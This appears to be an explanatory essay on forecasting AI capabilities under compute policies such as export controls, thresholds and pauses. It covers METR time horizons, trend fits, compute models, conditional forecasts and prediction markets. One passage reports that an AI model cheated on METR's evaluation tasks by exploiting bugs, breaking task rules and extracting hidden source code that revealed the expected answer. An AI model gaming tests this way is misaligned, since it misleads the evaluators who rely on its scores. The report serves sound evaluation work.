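# Forecasting AI capabilities under compute policies: why a compute variable is needed and what it costs in accuracy

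## Compute, capability and forecasts that depend on a policy

AI forecasters try to estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will reach a milestone such as doing all of a software engineer's work. Compute, the computing power used to build and run these systems, is central to much of this work. AI has improved as developers have used more compute, and governments can restrict access to it because it comes from specialised chips that few companies can make and that customs officers can stop at a border. States have begun to write policies about compute, and AI laboratories have begun to discuss limits on their own use of it. Anyone evaluating such a measure needs estimates of AI capability with and without it.

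### What developers spend compute on

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses to produce one model, in a long run that adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until its output is good. Experiment compute is used for research runs, most of them far smaller, in which staff look for better methods. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time somebody runs it. All three use largely the same chips, so a company that loses a fifth of its supply has some choice over which uses to cut. For instance, it might limit customers' usage to protect the next big training run.

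*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists data and algorithmic progress as inputs alongside compute. Drawing on work up to 2023, it gives a reason to expect compute to become the limiting input before data does, because when a developer divides a training budget well, the need for data grows at only about half the rate of compute.

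Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability. In the article's example, the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved about every nine months, which is a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, a year. The estimate has wide error bars, and Epoch AI warns that progress on a single test probably overstates general progress.

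Where the better methods come from matters for policy, because a chip shortage would slow them too if they come from large-scale trial and error, but would do little to slow them if they come from theoretical insight. Epoch AI leans towards the view that hardware drives the improvement in methods, partly because algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates in areas as far from deep learning as chess engines, but it recommends holding that conclusion only tentatively.

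Effective compute puts the two together. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Suppose that a developer's last model took 10^26 FLOP and that the methods of that time had an efficiency of 1. The numbers below are illustrative, except for 2.5, which is the ImageNet rate.

| A year later | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
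|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 | 10 × 10^26 |
| Cap on the size of training runs | 1 × 10^26 | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Same cap, and less experiment compute | 1 × 10^26 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The cap stops all growth in training compute, but the developer still has 2.5 times the effective compute of the year before. If capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles (a common simplification), the capped developer makes about 40% of the progress it would have made without the cap. If experiment compute is also cut, the share falls to about 18%.

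Methods can also start improving in efficiency faster when training compute does not start growing faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research inside the AI developer Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, chiefly to staff using models as research assistants. The finding covers only one company, and the scores are on that company's own version of a public index.

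### The time horizon

Capability also needs a unit, and METR proposed the most widely used one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. The paper gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

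METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of its hundred-odd tasks. Where it has no reliable timings it falls back on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs the AI model six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating. Last, it fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures. In simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

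P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 0.8, which comes to h divided by 4^(1/k). If k were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

A 50% time horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a model succeeds half the time on each task of that length. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, but when METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is also measured by how long the work takes a person new to the project, such as a freelancer, who is slower than someone who already knows the code.

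METR's method is less reliable for the strongest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes to bracket the model's ability, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In February 2026 METR estimated that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. She works at METR and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

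Cheating is a separate problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs where the model exploited bugs or broke the task's rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same setup.

METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The latest reported time horizon for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about one human working week, and it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026)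 relays these figures from the news site The Information without an error range, so they should be treated with caution. A working week is also well beyond the 16 hours at which Time Horizon 1.1 stops being reliable.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that, according to internal data from OpenAI and Google, AI performs far below its benchmark horizons on real research work, and that the gap is widening. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. A time horizon is best read as a measure of skill at software tasks that a computer can grade.

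### Trend fits and compute models

A trend fit is a curve that a forecaster fits to past capability scores against the calendar and then extends. For the time horizon the curve is usually an exponential:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at a starting date t₀ and *d* is the doubling time. Cotra made a forecast this way in January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so two doublings would give a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

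Such a forecast depends mostly on the doubling time, and METR's estimates of it have changed with the period covered. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by a member of METR's staff, extrapolates two trends to the point where AI can do a month (167 hours) of human software work. AI reaches that point at the end of 2027 if the four-month doubling time seen since 2024 continues, and at the end of 2029 if the seven-month doubling time seen since 2019 does. The post advises against extending either trend much further, because by then AI may be speeding up AI research and growth in compute may be running into limits.

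A compute model has computing power as an explicit input. The forecaster supplies a path for compute over the coming years, and the model returns a path for capability. An early example is Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it, the model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates what share of them AI can do. That share, together with experiment compute and the compute that runs the AI workers, determines how much research gets done. Research makes methods more efficient. That efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how many more tasks AI can do.

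*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* presents a later design from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI developer's coding work. The model estimates the effective compute needed for that milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, so it shares data with forecasts that extend the time-horizon trend directly. It also allows for the possibility that growth in compute and staff may slow, that AI may speed up research, and that each doubling of the horizon may come more easily than the one before. In December 2025, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 with one author's settings, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for the model's likely mistakes. The group has since shifted towards earlier dates. It says that only some of the settings rest on data and that the rest are intuitive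 guesses.

### What will happen, and what would happen if

Cotra's 24 hours is a level forecast: a figure for where capability will stand on a given date. Whoever makes one has to allow, openly or not, for what governments and laboratories may do in the meantime. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, does so openly. He thinks it possible that AI will automate its own research in 2027, and adds that his dates lengthen if laboratories or governments act together to slow development. If a forecaster gives a pause a probability *p*, the expected level is

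p × (level with a pause) + (1 − p) × (level without one)

A minister deciding whether to order the pause has no use for the blend. She needs the two levels separately.

A policy-conditional forecast gives a baseline and a policy effect. The baseline is the forecast without the policy, and the policy effect is the difference the policy makes, in capability or in months of delay. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and would double every four months without the policy, but every six months with it. After a year, the horizon would be 320 hours without the policy and 160 hours with it. The policy effect is a halving of the horizon after a year, or a six-month delay in reaching 320 hours.

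A forecast can be wrong about the level of capability but right about the effect of a policy, or the reverse. If the true starting point were 20 hours instead of 40, both forecast levels would be wrong by a factor of two, but the ratio between them would still be right. If the measure stretched the doubling time only to five months, the baseline forecast would be right but the estimated effect would be far off, because the horizon with the measure would reach about 211 hours. Once the date arrives, anybody can check a level forecast against what happened, but nobody can check a policy effect this way because only one of the two paths takes place.

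A forecast of AI capability "if a pause occurs" can also be misread. Governments are more likely to impose a pause when models have turned out alarmingly capable, so a sensible forecaster might predict higher capability given a pause than without one. That inference from news of a pause is correct, but it doesn't tell the minister how her own order would affect capability.

### Four kinds of measure

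Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips, or of the machines that make them, to particular countries. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. Until then, the US government had blocked Chinese buyers from getting that class of chip. The administration had to judge how much sooner Chinese developers would reach a given capability with those chips than without them.

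A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the duties that follow began to apply in August 2025. In September 2025, California's legislature chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a law on frontier developers. Both laws attach duties to large training runs, but neither forbids them. Legislators had to ask which future models a fixed threshold would cover, and how capable a model could become while staying below it.

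A training pause temporarily halts or slows large runs, by order or by agreement. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown at the leading laboratories. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, and that Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. A laboratory's decision whether to join depends in large part on what its staff and chips would do during the pause and how quickly it would make up the lost progress afterwards.

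Chip supply shocks can have causes other than AI policy. In October 2025 China announced licensing rules for rare-earth materials that extended to advanced chip production, then suspended them the following month. During those weeks the United States and its allies had to consider what would happen to AI development if production fell. Chips already in data centres would have kept working, so the first effect would have been slower growth in compute.

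## Why a trend in calendar time cannot answer a policy question

Export controls, thresholds, pauses and supply shocks affect capability by changing how much compute developers have or how they may use it. A trend fit has no term for either. Taking logarithms of the exponential curve gives a straight line:

log₂ H(t) = a + b·t

Here H is the 50% time horizon, t is the date in years, a sets the height of the line, and b is the number of doublings a year. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, so b is 12/7, or about 1.7.

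An analyst who wants to know what a chip shortage would do has to ask how far H moves when compute, C, moves. Since C does not appear in the formula, the answer is

∂ log₂ H(t) / ∂ log₂ C = 0

at every date and for every measure. The line gives the same horizon for the end of 2027 whether developers triple their chips or lose half of them. This zero comes from the choice of formula, not from evidence, and the person who drew the line may well believe that compute matters a great deal. The caution in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* about limits to growth in compute doesn't alter either of the post's lines, and a reader who wants to know how much later the milestones would come has to supply the number.

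The post's slower line reaches month-long tasks two years after the faster one, but it can't serve as the forecast with restrictions. It is fit to a longer stretch of years, not to a period of scarce chips. The gap between the lines also depends on the success rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the slower line's date by about a year and the faster line's by only a few months.

### What the slope contains

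The slope b is a sum of several things, and a compute measure affects only some of them. Suppose the horizon depends on training compute C and on the efficiency of the methods, A:

log₂ H = k + ε_C·log₂ C + ε_A·log₂ A

The two ε terms are elasticities: a 1% rise in C raises H by about ε_C per cent. If C grows by g_C doublings a year and A by g_A, then

b = ε_C·g_C + ε_A·g_A

To include experiment compute, write g_A = m + φ·g_X, where g_X is its growth, φ is the elasticity of methods with respect to it, and m is the rate at which methods would improve if experiment compute stood still. The slope becomes

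b = ε_C·g_C + ε_A·m + ε_A·φ·g_X

A trend fit estimates only the total, 1.7 doublings a year. A cap on the size of training runs lowers g_C, while a general chip shortage lowers both g_C and g_X. Neither directly changes m, which depends on ideas and staff. To forecast a policy's effect, an analyst needs to know how much of the total comes from each term.

### Two worlds with the same past

In two hypothetical worlds, the time horizon has doubled every seven months, or 1.71 times a year, and compute has grown fourfold a year, which is two doublings. In the first world, compute drives all the growth in the horizon, so ε_C is 1.71 / 2, or about 0.86. In the second, methods that improve with time alone drive all of it, so ε_C is zero. When the horizon reaches 10 hours, a government in each world halves the growth of compute, from two doublings a year to one.

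| | Compute drives everything | Methods improve with time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Past doubling time | 7 months | 7 months |
| Doubling time with the measure | 14 months | 7 months |
| Horizon after 28 months without the measure | 160 hours | 160 hours |
| Horizon after 28 months with the measure | 40 hours | 160 hours |
| Delay in reaching 160 hours | 28 months | none |

A trend fitted on the day of the measure would give the same forecast in both worlds, and it would be right in the second and wrong by a factor of four in the first.

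The real world presumably lies somewhere between. Let *s* be the share of the slope that comes from growth in compute, by any route, and let *r* be the fraction of that growth that survives the measure. The new doubling time is then

7 / (1 − s·(1 − r)) months

With s = 0.5 and compute growth halved, the horizon doubles about every 9.3 months. The illustrative developer in the earlier table increased its compute fourfold a year while its methods became 2.5 times as efficient. If methods don't depend on experiment compute, its s is about 0.6, and halving compute growth gives a doubling every 10 months. If some of the gain in methods came from experiments, s is higher, and a shortage that also cuts experiments slows the horizon's growth more.

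It might seem that the forecaster could find s by adding compute to the regression:

log₂ H = k + ε·log₂ C + m·t

In this equation, m is the rate of improvement from time alone, in doublings of the horizon per year. If compute has grown at a steady rate g, log₂ C is a straight line in time, and the equation becomes a straight line with slope ε·g + m. With g = 2, the pairs (ε = 0.86, m = 0), (ε = 0.5, m = 0.71) and (ε = 0, m = 1.71) fit the past equally well. More data points with the same steady compute growth would not distinguish them.

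Actual compute departs from its trend, and these departures give some information about ε, but usually not much. Suppose a forecaster has 20 models, compute that departs from its trend by about 0.3 doublings, and horizons that depart from theirs by about 0.7. The standard error on ε is then roughly 0.7 / (0.3 × √20), or about 0.5, which is large when the two worlds disagree only over the range from 0 to 0.86. The departures may also mislead, because developers tend to give unusually large compute budgets to models that use a promising new method, so part of the apparent effect of compute may come from the method.

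Waiting for the measure to take effect would eventually separate the worlds, but slowly, because they diverge by about 0.86 doublings a year after the cut. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about 3.6 doublings, so the gap would take about four years to grow as wide as the uncertainty about that one model. Measuring many models would shorten the wait, but it would probably still be longer than a minister has.

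Any forecast conditional on policy therefore needs a compute variable. Estimating that variable's coefficient requires cases where compute changed for reasons unrelated to the date or the quality of the methods.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a related problem in the 1970s, when governments used forecasting models to choose among policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) accepted that these models forecast well over short periods but argued that this was irrelevant to whether they could evaluate a policy. The models' equations describe how people behave given the policies they expect, so a change of policy changes the equations too. One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Two economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms believed the credit was permanent. Lucas worked out what happens if firms know that the credit is usually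 absent for about five years and then available for about one. Firms hurry to buy while the credit lasts, and the amount of equipment they want jumps by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit formula gives. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce that ratio somewhat.

The critique also applies to compute models. Their elasticities are estimated from years in which laboratories expected more chips every year and divided them between training and experiments accordingly. A laboratory that expects a permanent cap has reason to move staff to work on more efficient methods, while one that expects its chips back in six months might leave its teams where they are. The same cut in FLOP could therefore have different effects depending on how long the laboratory expects it to last, and an elasticity estimated from years of expected growth might fit neither case.

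Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, blames most breakdowns of economic forecasts on sudden shifts in average levels, and argues that a model can forecast badly and still be useful for policy. Lucas's argument was nonetheless influential. Sims (1982) reported a widespread belief that economists could not justify using such models to project the effects of different policies and choose the best one.

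### Asking experts conditional questions

A decision-maker could ask experts instead of using a model. For example, they could ask, "What will be the longest 50% time horizon of any Chinese developer's model at the end of 2027 if the United States stops H200 sales by March, and what will it be if sales continue?" Experts can take into account smuggling, stockpiles, lawsuits and domestic chip production, most of which a small compute model leaves out.

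Many AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026, including Cotra's, give a date without a condition of this kind. The blogger thezvi says that a coordinated slowdown would push his dates back, but he doesn't say by how much.

Even a carefully worded question can produce a large error if the expert treats a pause as evidence that models have become alarmingly capable. Suppose AI progress this year is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a pause, the horizon at the end of the year will be 320 hours if progress is fast and 80 if it is slow, and a pause halves either figure. The government has an 80% chance of ordering a pause if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow.

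| | Expected horizon with a pause | Expected horizon without one |
|---|---|---|
| If the forecaster learns whether the government ordered a pause | 153 hours | 122 hours |
| If the government decides regardless of progress | 100 hours | 200 hours |

An expert who answers the question as written should give the first row. There the pause appears to raise the horizon by a quarter, because news of a pause makes it 94% likely that progress is fast. The minister needs the second row, where the pause halves the horizon.

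The forecasting company FutureSearch works on the same problem for grantmakers and other decision-makers. It considers the most dangerous failure to be when a decision-maker mistakes an ordinary conditional forecast for a causal one without noticing. It treats a conditional forecast as causal only under four assumptions: a specific person or body is deciding, the decider supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to undo.

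AI policy questions often break at least one of these assumptions. A question about "a global pause before 2030" doesn't specify who would decide, and it leaves years in which events could prompt the decision. Chip rules have also been easy to undo, as the American reversal on the H200 and China's reversal on rare earths showed. A question about a licensing decision that one department will make next month fits the assumptions much better, especially if officials share what they know with the panel.

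To predict the effect of an untried measure, such as halving the growth of compute, an expert needs a value of s, even if she never writes it down. With s = 0.2 she should expect the doubling time to rise from 7 months to about 7.8, and with s = 0.9 to about 12.7. Two experts may disagree this much and still have the same view of the past. Asking them for s directly would at least expose the disagreement, but the result would be a compute model with elasticities supplied by judgment. Much of the AI Futures Project's model already works this way.

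Asking experts can therefore stand in for a compute model when a specific decision is near and resembles many earlier ones on which the experts have had feedback. A typical grant decision meets these conditions, but for compute policies there is hardly any record of earlier decisions to learn from.

### Conditional prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price works as a probability. A conditional market adds a second event and refunds everyone if that event doesn't occur. Conditional markets are attractive for policy because the price difference between a market conditional on a measure and one conditional on its absence appears to show the measure's effect. Futarchy is the proposal to make decisions by comparing such prices.

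The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that the prices give P(A|B), the probability of A when traders see that B has happened. A decision needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if somebody brings B about. One example is a market on nuclear war conditional on President Trump enforcing a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would count the danger of the no-fly zone itself, but they would also infer that a president who ordered one was inclined to take other risks. That inference would raise the price even though the no-fly zone didn't cause the inclination. The same would happen in a market on AI capability conditional on a pause, for the reason in the table above.

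Market prices can mislead even if the organiser promises to do whatever the market recommends, so that nobody's hidden motives affect the choice. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. She thinks coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar for heads, and refund the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but she should bid more for coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and she will win. An untested chip control is more like coin B because its effect could be very large or close to nothing, so bids for it could also be too high.

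One commenter on the post argues that the distortion occurs only while the contract is unlikely to trigger. Once a trader's own bid could help cause coin B to be flipped, she risks paying for a bad coin and should bid less. On this view, the market could still select the best option even if the prices of the losing options are inaccurate estimates of how they would have turned out. That might be enough for a minister who wants only a ranking, but a forecaster who needs the size of a policy effect needs both prices to be accurate, since the effect is the difference between them.

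The economist Robin Hanson regards the problem as uncommon and fixable. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, he recommends revealing the decision-makers' information to traders or letting people who have it trade, and announcing clearly when the decision is about to be made. He also describes a stronger remedy, in which the decision-maker commits to rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders bet on the outcome given double ones and a change, and separately given double ones and no change. The coin flip doesn't depend on how fast AI is progressing, so the difference between the two prices estimates the policy's effect.

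Randomising would work for a compute measure in principle, but double ones come up once in 36 rolls, so the market would refund nearly all of its bets and traders would have little reason to research them. The government would also have to convince traders that it would decide its export policy by coin toss. Randomising is more practical at a smaller scale. A laboratory could give extra experiment compute to randomly chosen research teams and compare their results with those of its other teams, which would give direct evidence on φ at one company.

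A conditional market can replace a compute model when the decision is random or when traders know everything the decision-maker knows. It also needs enough traders with relevant knowledge and an outcome that resolves soon. For AI, most of the people best placed to know what a chip cut would do work at laboratories, and the outcome is often a capability score that evaluators struggle to measure.

### Learning from past measures

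If governments had restricted compute many times, an analyst could skip both the experts and the formula and look at what followed. The usual design compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same dates:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Subtracting the second change removes what would have happened with time alone, which a trend in calendar time cannot separate out. This is close to the evidence needed in the two-worlds example, because the affected group lost compute while the same amount of time passed for everyone.

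There have been few such events in AI. The European and Californian thresholds do not cap compute, and China's rare-earth rules ended too soon for any effect to show up in capability scores. Export controls have lasted longer, and Chinese laboratories working with fewer chips are the nearest thing to a natural experiment, although they differ from American laboratories in many other ways.

Spillovers are a problem even when the comparison is good. If restricted developers learn from methods that unrestricted developers publish, they lose less than they would if everyone faced the same limit. Suppose a control cuts one country's chips and that country's models fall six months behind. A worldwide cap of the same proportion could set models back by more than six months, because nobody outside the cap would be producing methods to copy. A study of past controls could replace a compute model for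 predicting the effect of a small change to the same kind of control, but it would be a poor guide to a first global cap.

### Methods from macroeconomics

Monetary economists face a similar problem. A central bank wants to know what a different interest rate would do, but it has only one economy and one history to learn from. Economists' replies to the Lucas critique are the most developed argument that policy effects can be forecast from past data without a full model of the economy.

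Sims (1986), in *Are Forecasting Models Usable for Policy Analysis?*, argues that they are if the analyst adds identifying assumptions, which are claims about cause and effect that the data alone cannot supply. He grants that all such assumptions are uncertain, but he sees an advantage in his preferred type of model, the vector autoregression, because analysts can measure how uncertain its assumptions are. A vector autoregression predicts each variable from past values of all the variables. In the recursive version, the analyst orders the variables and lets each respond immediately to those before it. Stock and Watson point out that changing the order changes the equations and coefficients. Inflation, unemployment and an interest rate can be ordered in six ways. A structural version uses economic theory to sort out the immediate links between the variables.

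If compute is ordered before capability, a surprise jump in both is treated as an effect of compute, whereas the reverse order treats it as good results attracting money for chips. Both processes probably operate, and a quarterly series in which compute and capability rise together gives no reason to prefer either order.

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, ask when an analyst can safely ignore the Lucas critique. In their model, a central bank switches at random between a regime of low money growth, averaging 30 years, and one of high money growth, averaging ten. The public cannot see which regime is in force and infers it from money growth. An intervention has direct effects, which a fixed-regime forecast captures, and expectations-formation effects, which appear when the public starts to believe that the regime has changed. For each intervention, they compute how far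 the direct effects depart from the baseline, in standard deviations of normal historical variation. They call an intervention modest if that number is well below two.

How long the surprises last matters a lot. If each month's surprise counts equally, the statistic over K months is the sum of the surprises divided by √K. A single surprise of two standard deviations in a year gives 2/√12, or about 0.6. Surprises of only 0.7 standard deviations in each of the twelve months give 8.4/√12, or about 2.4. This partly explains why Leeper and Zha found that a small but persistent intervention is more likely to upset a forecasting model than a large, brief one. Their test classes many of the Federal Reserve's routine choices as modest, even though some shift forecasts enough to matter.

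The test would be useful for AI if there were a history of routine variation in compute policy from which to estimate the standard deviation. A few months' delay to one batch of chip licences might well pass the test, but halving compute growth for several years almost certainly would not. Governments and laboratories most want to evaluate large, lasting measures.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, try to forecast the effect of a new policy rule while respecting the critique. They combine several past policy surprises that led people to expect different future paths of policy. They assume that the economy responds in proportion to the size of a shock, and that policy affects people only through the path they expect it to take. Under these assumptions, any new rule has the same effect as a mixture of past surprises that creates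 the same expectations from the start.

Suppose one past surprise cut chip supply by 10% in the first quarter only, and another cut it by 10% in the first quarter and 5% in the second. A government proposes a 10% cut in both quarters. Twice the second surprise minus the first gives exactly that path. If the first surprise lowered the time horizon a year later by 1% and the second lowered it by 2%, the forecast for the proposal is a fall of 2 × 2% − 1% = 3%. These two surprises can't be combined to match a proposal that also covers the third quarter, because neither changed supply that late. In general, matching a path over T periods exactly requires T distinct surprises, and with fewer the analyst chooses the closest mixture.

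McKay and Wolf test the method with two well-known series of monetary policy surprises, one short-lived and one more gradual. They use these series to predict how the economy would respond to a fall in investment under five alternative policies. They find that the mixture reproduces four of the policies quite accurately, but not the fifth, which holds the interest rate fixed.

For compute, nobody has a comparable set of surprises with measured effects on capability. The assumptions are also harder to defend. If AI speeds up AI research, doubling a compute cut might more than double the loss of capability, because the cut also slows the research that would have helped offset it. McKay and Wolf say their method is less suited to policies that change where the economy settles in the long run, such as a new inflation target. A permanent cap on training runs is a similar case, because it is meant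 to change the path of AI for good. The method could work for short, reversible changes in chip supply once several have happened and somebody has measured their effects.

All of these approaches need a change in compute that didn't come from the passage of time or from better training methods. Governments have produced few such changes. Developers produce them whenever they train several sizes of model in one family with the same methods at about the same date. Comparing those models can determine ε_C, but it provides little evidence about φ, because a developer's research teams have the same experiment compute whichever size of model the developer trains.

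## How a compute model turns computing power into capability

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) checked a compute model using families of AI models that differ mainly in training compute. Under the compute model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Historical data alone can't establish this, because compute and the time horizon rose steadily over the same years. The result depends on a series of assumptions, and anyone who uses the compute model to judge a policy has to decide which of them to believe.

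### From compute to the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start from two quantities that grew exponentially at nearly the same rate from 2019 to 2025: METR's 50% time horizon and the compute OpenAI used for research and development, meaning training and experiments but not inference. They estimated this compute from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's spending data, converting dollars into FLOP with some guesswork about which chips the company used and what they cost.

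The model's first equation links the horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A·C)

The model is Y = F(A·C), where Y is the 50% time horizon, A is the efficiency of the methods, C is training compute, and F can be any smooth function. It assumes that doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, so a developer with a fixed C could keep extending the horizon by improving A.

The next equation describes where better methods come from:

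dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Economists use equations of this form to describe how research produces ideas. E is experiment compute, and λ sets how much the pace of progress rises with E. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become as methods get better. If λ and β are both 1, a developer whose methods have become twice as efficient needs twice the experiment compute to keep improving them by the same percentage each year.

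This equation has no term for researchers or for the passage of time, and the derivation depends mainly on that omission. In the earlier decomposition of the trend, m was the rate at which methods would keep improving if experiment compute stayed constant. Here m is zero in the long run, so the model describes the hypothetical world in which compute drives all the growth in the horizon and s, the share of the trend that comes from compute, equals 1.

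If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth of A settles at a fixed multiple of it:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

where g_A and g_E are growth rates. If methods improved faster than this, the growing difficulty of finding improvements would outpace the growth in experiments, and progress would slow until the two balanced. Whitfill and colleagues judge that the adjustment takes only months, because compute is growing so quickly. If λ is 1, half of any gap closes in the time that experiment compute takes to double, which is six months when compute quadruples every year and a year when it only doubles. If experiment compute stops growing altogether, there is no such period, and progress in methods fades gradually. The formula therefore suits a slowdown better than a freeze.

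The rest is mostly calculus. Differentiating the first equation gives the growth of the horizon:

g_Y = ε_C · (g_C + g_A)

Here ε_C is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues substitute the long-run growth of A and assume that training compute and experiment compute both rise in proportion to their total:

g_Y = ε_C · (1 + λ/β) · g_(C+E)

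The last step is to treat ε_C as constant. The earlier equations imply it was constant in the past, because the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. Treating it as constant beyond 2025 assumes that the same holds for models larger than any in the data.

A forecast then needs only one number from history, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. That ratio measures a causal effect only if the equation for dA/dt is right.

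### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε_C is constant using two model families released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes made with nearly identical methods. If the theory holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

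They measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. The resulting 30 data points span about four orders of magnitude of compute. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single shared slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The line levels off somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had more parameters but no more data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that would have given the same predicted training error if the developer had balanced model size and data well. This raised the R² to 0.949. A curve that lets ε_C fall as compute grows fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

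These results support a roughly constant ε_C of about 0.45, which means that doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37% when methods stay the same. The evidence is limited because the 30 points come from only two scale-ups, and several of them describe the same model on different benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. The test also doesn't show whether experiment compute produces better methods, since the methods in each family hardly change.

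Even so, the estimate narrows the range of possible policy effects. If training compute quadruples every year, an ε_C of 0.454 gives about 0.9 doublings of the horizon a year, a little over half of the 1.7 a year implied by the seven-month trend. Better methods have to account for the rest. If those methods don't depend on compute at all, s is about 0.53, and halving the growth of compute lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to about 9.5. If they depend on it entirely, the doubling time becomes 14 months. Most of the disagreement about compute models is over where the answer lies between those two figures.

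### A forecast from OpenAI's own plans

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its own compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, to show how much a slowdown could matter. They assumed that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the rate planned for 2029–2030, and that FLOP per dollar would keep rising as it had since 2018. On this path, compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

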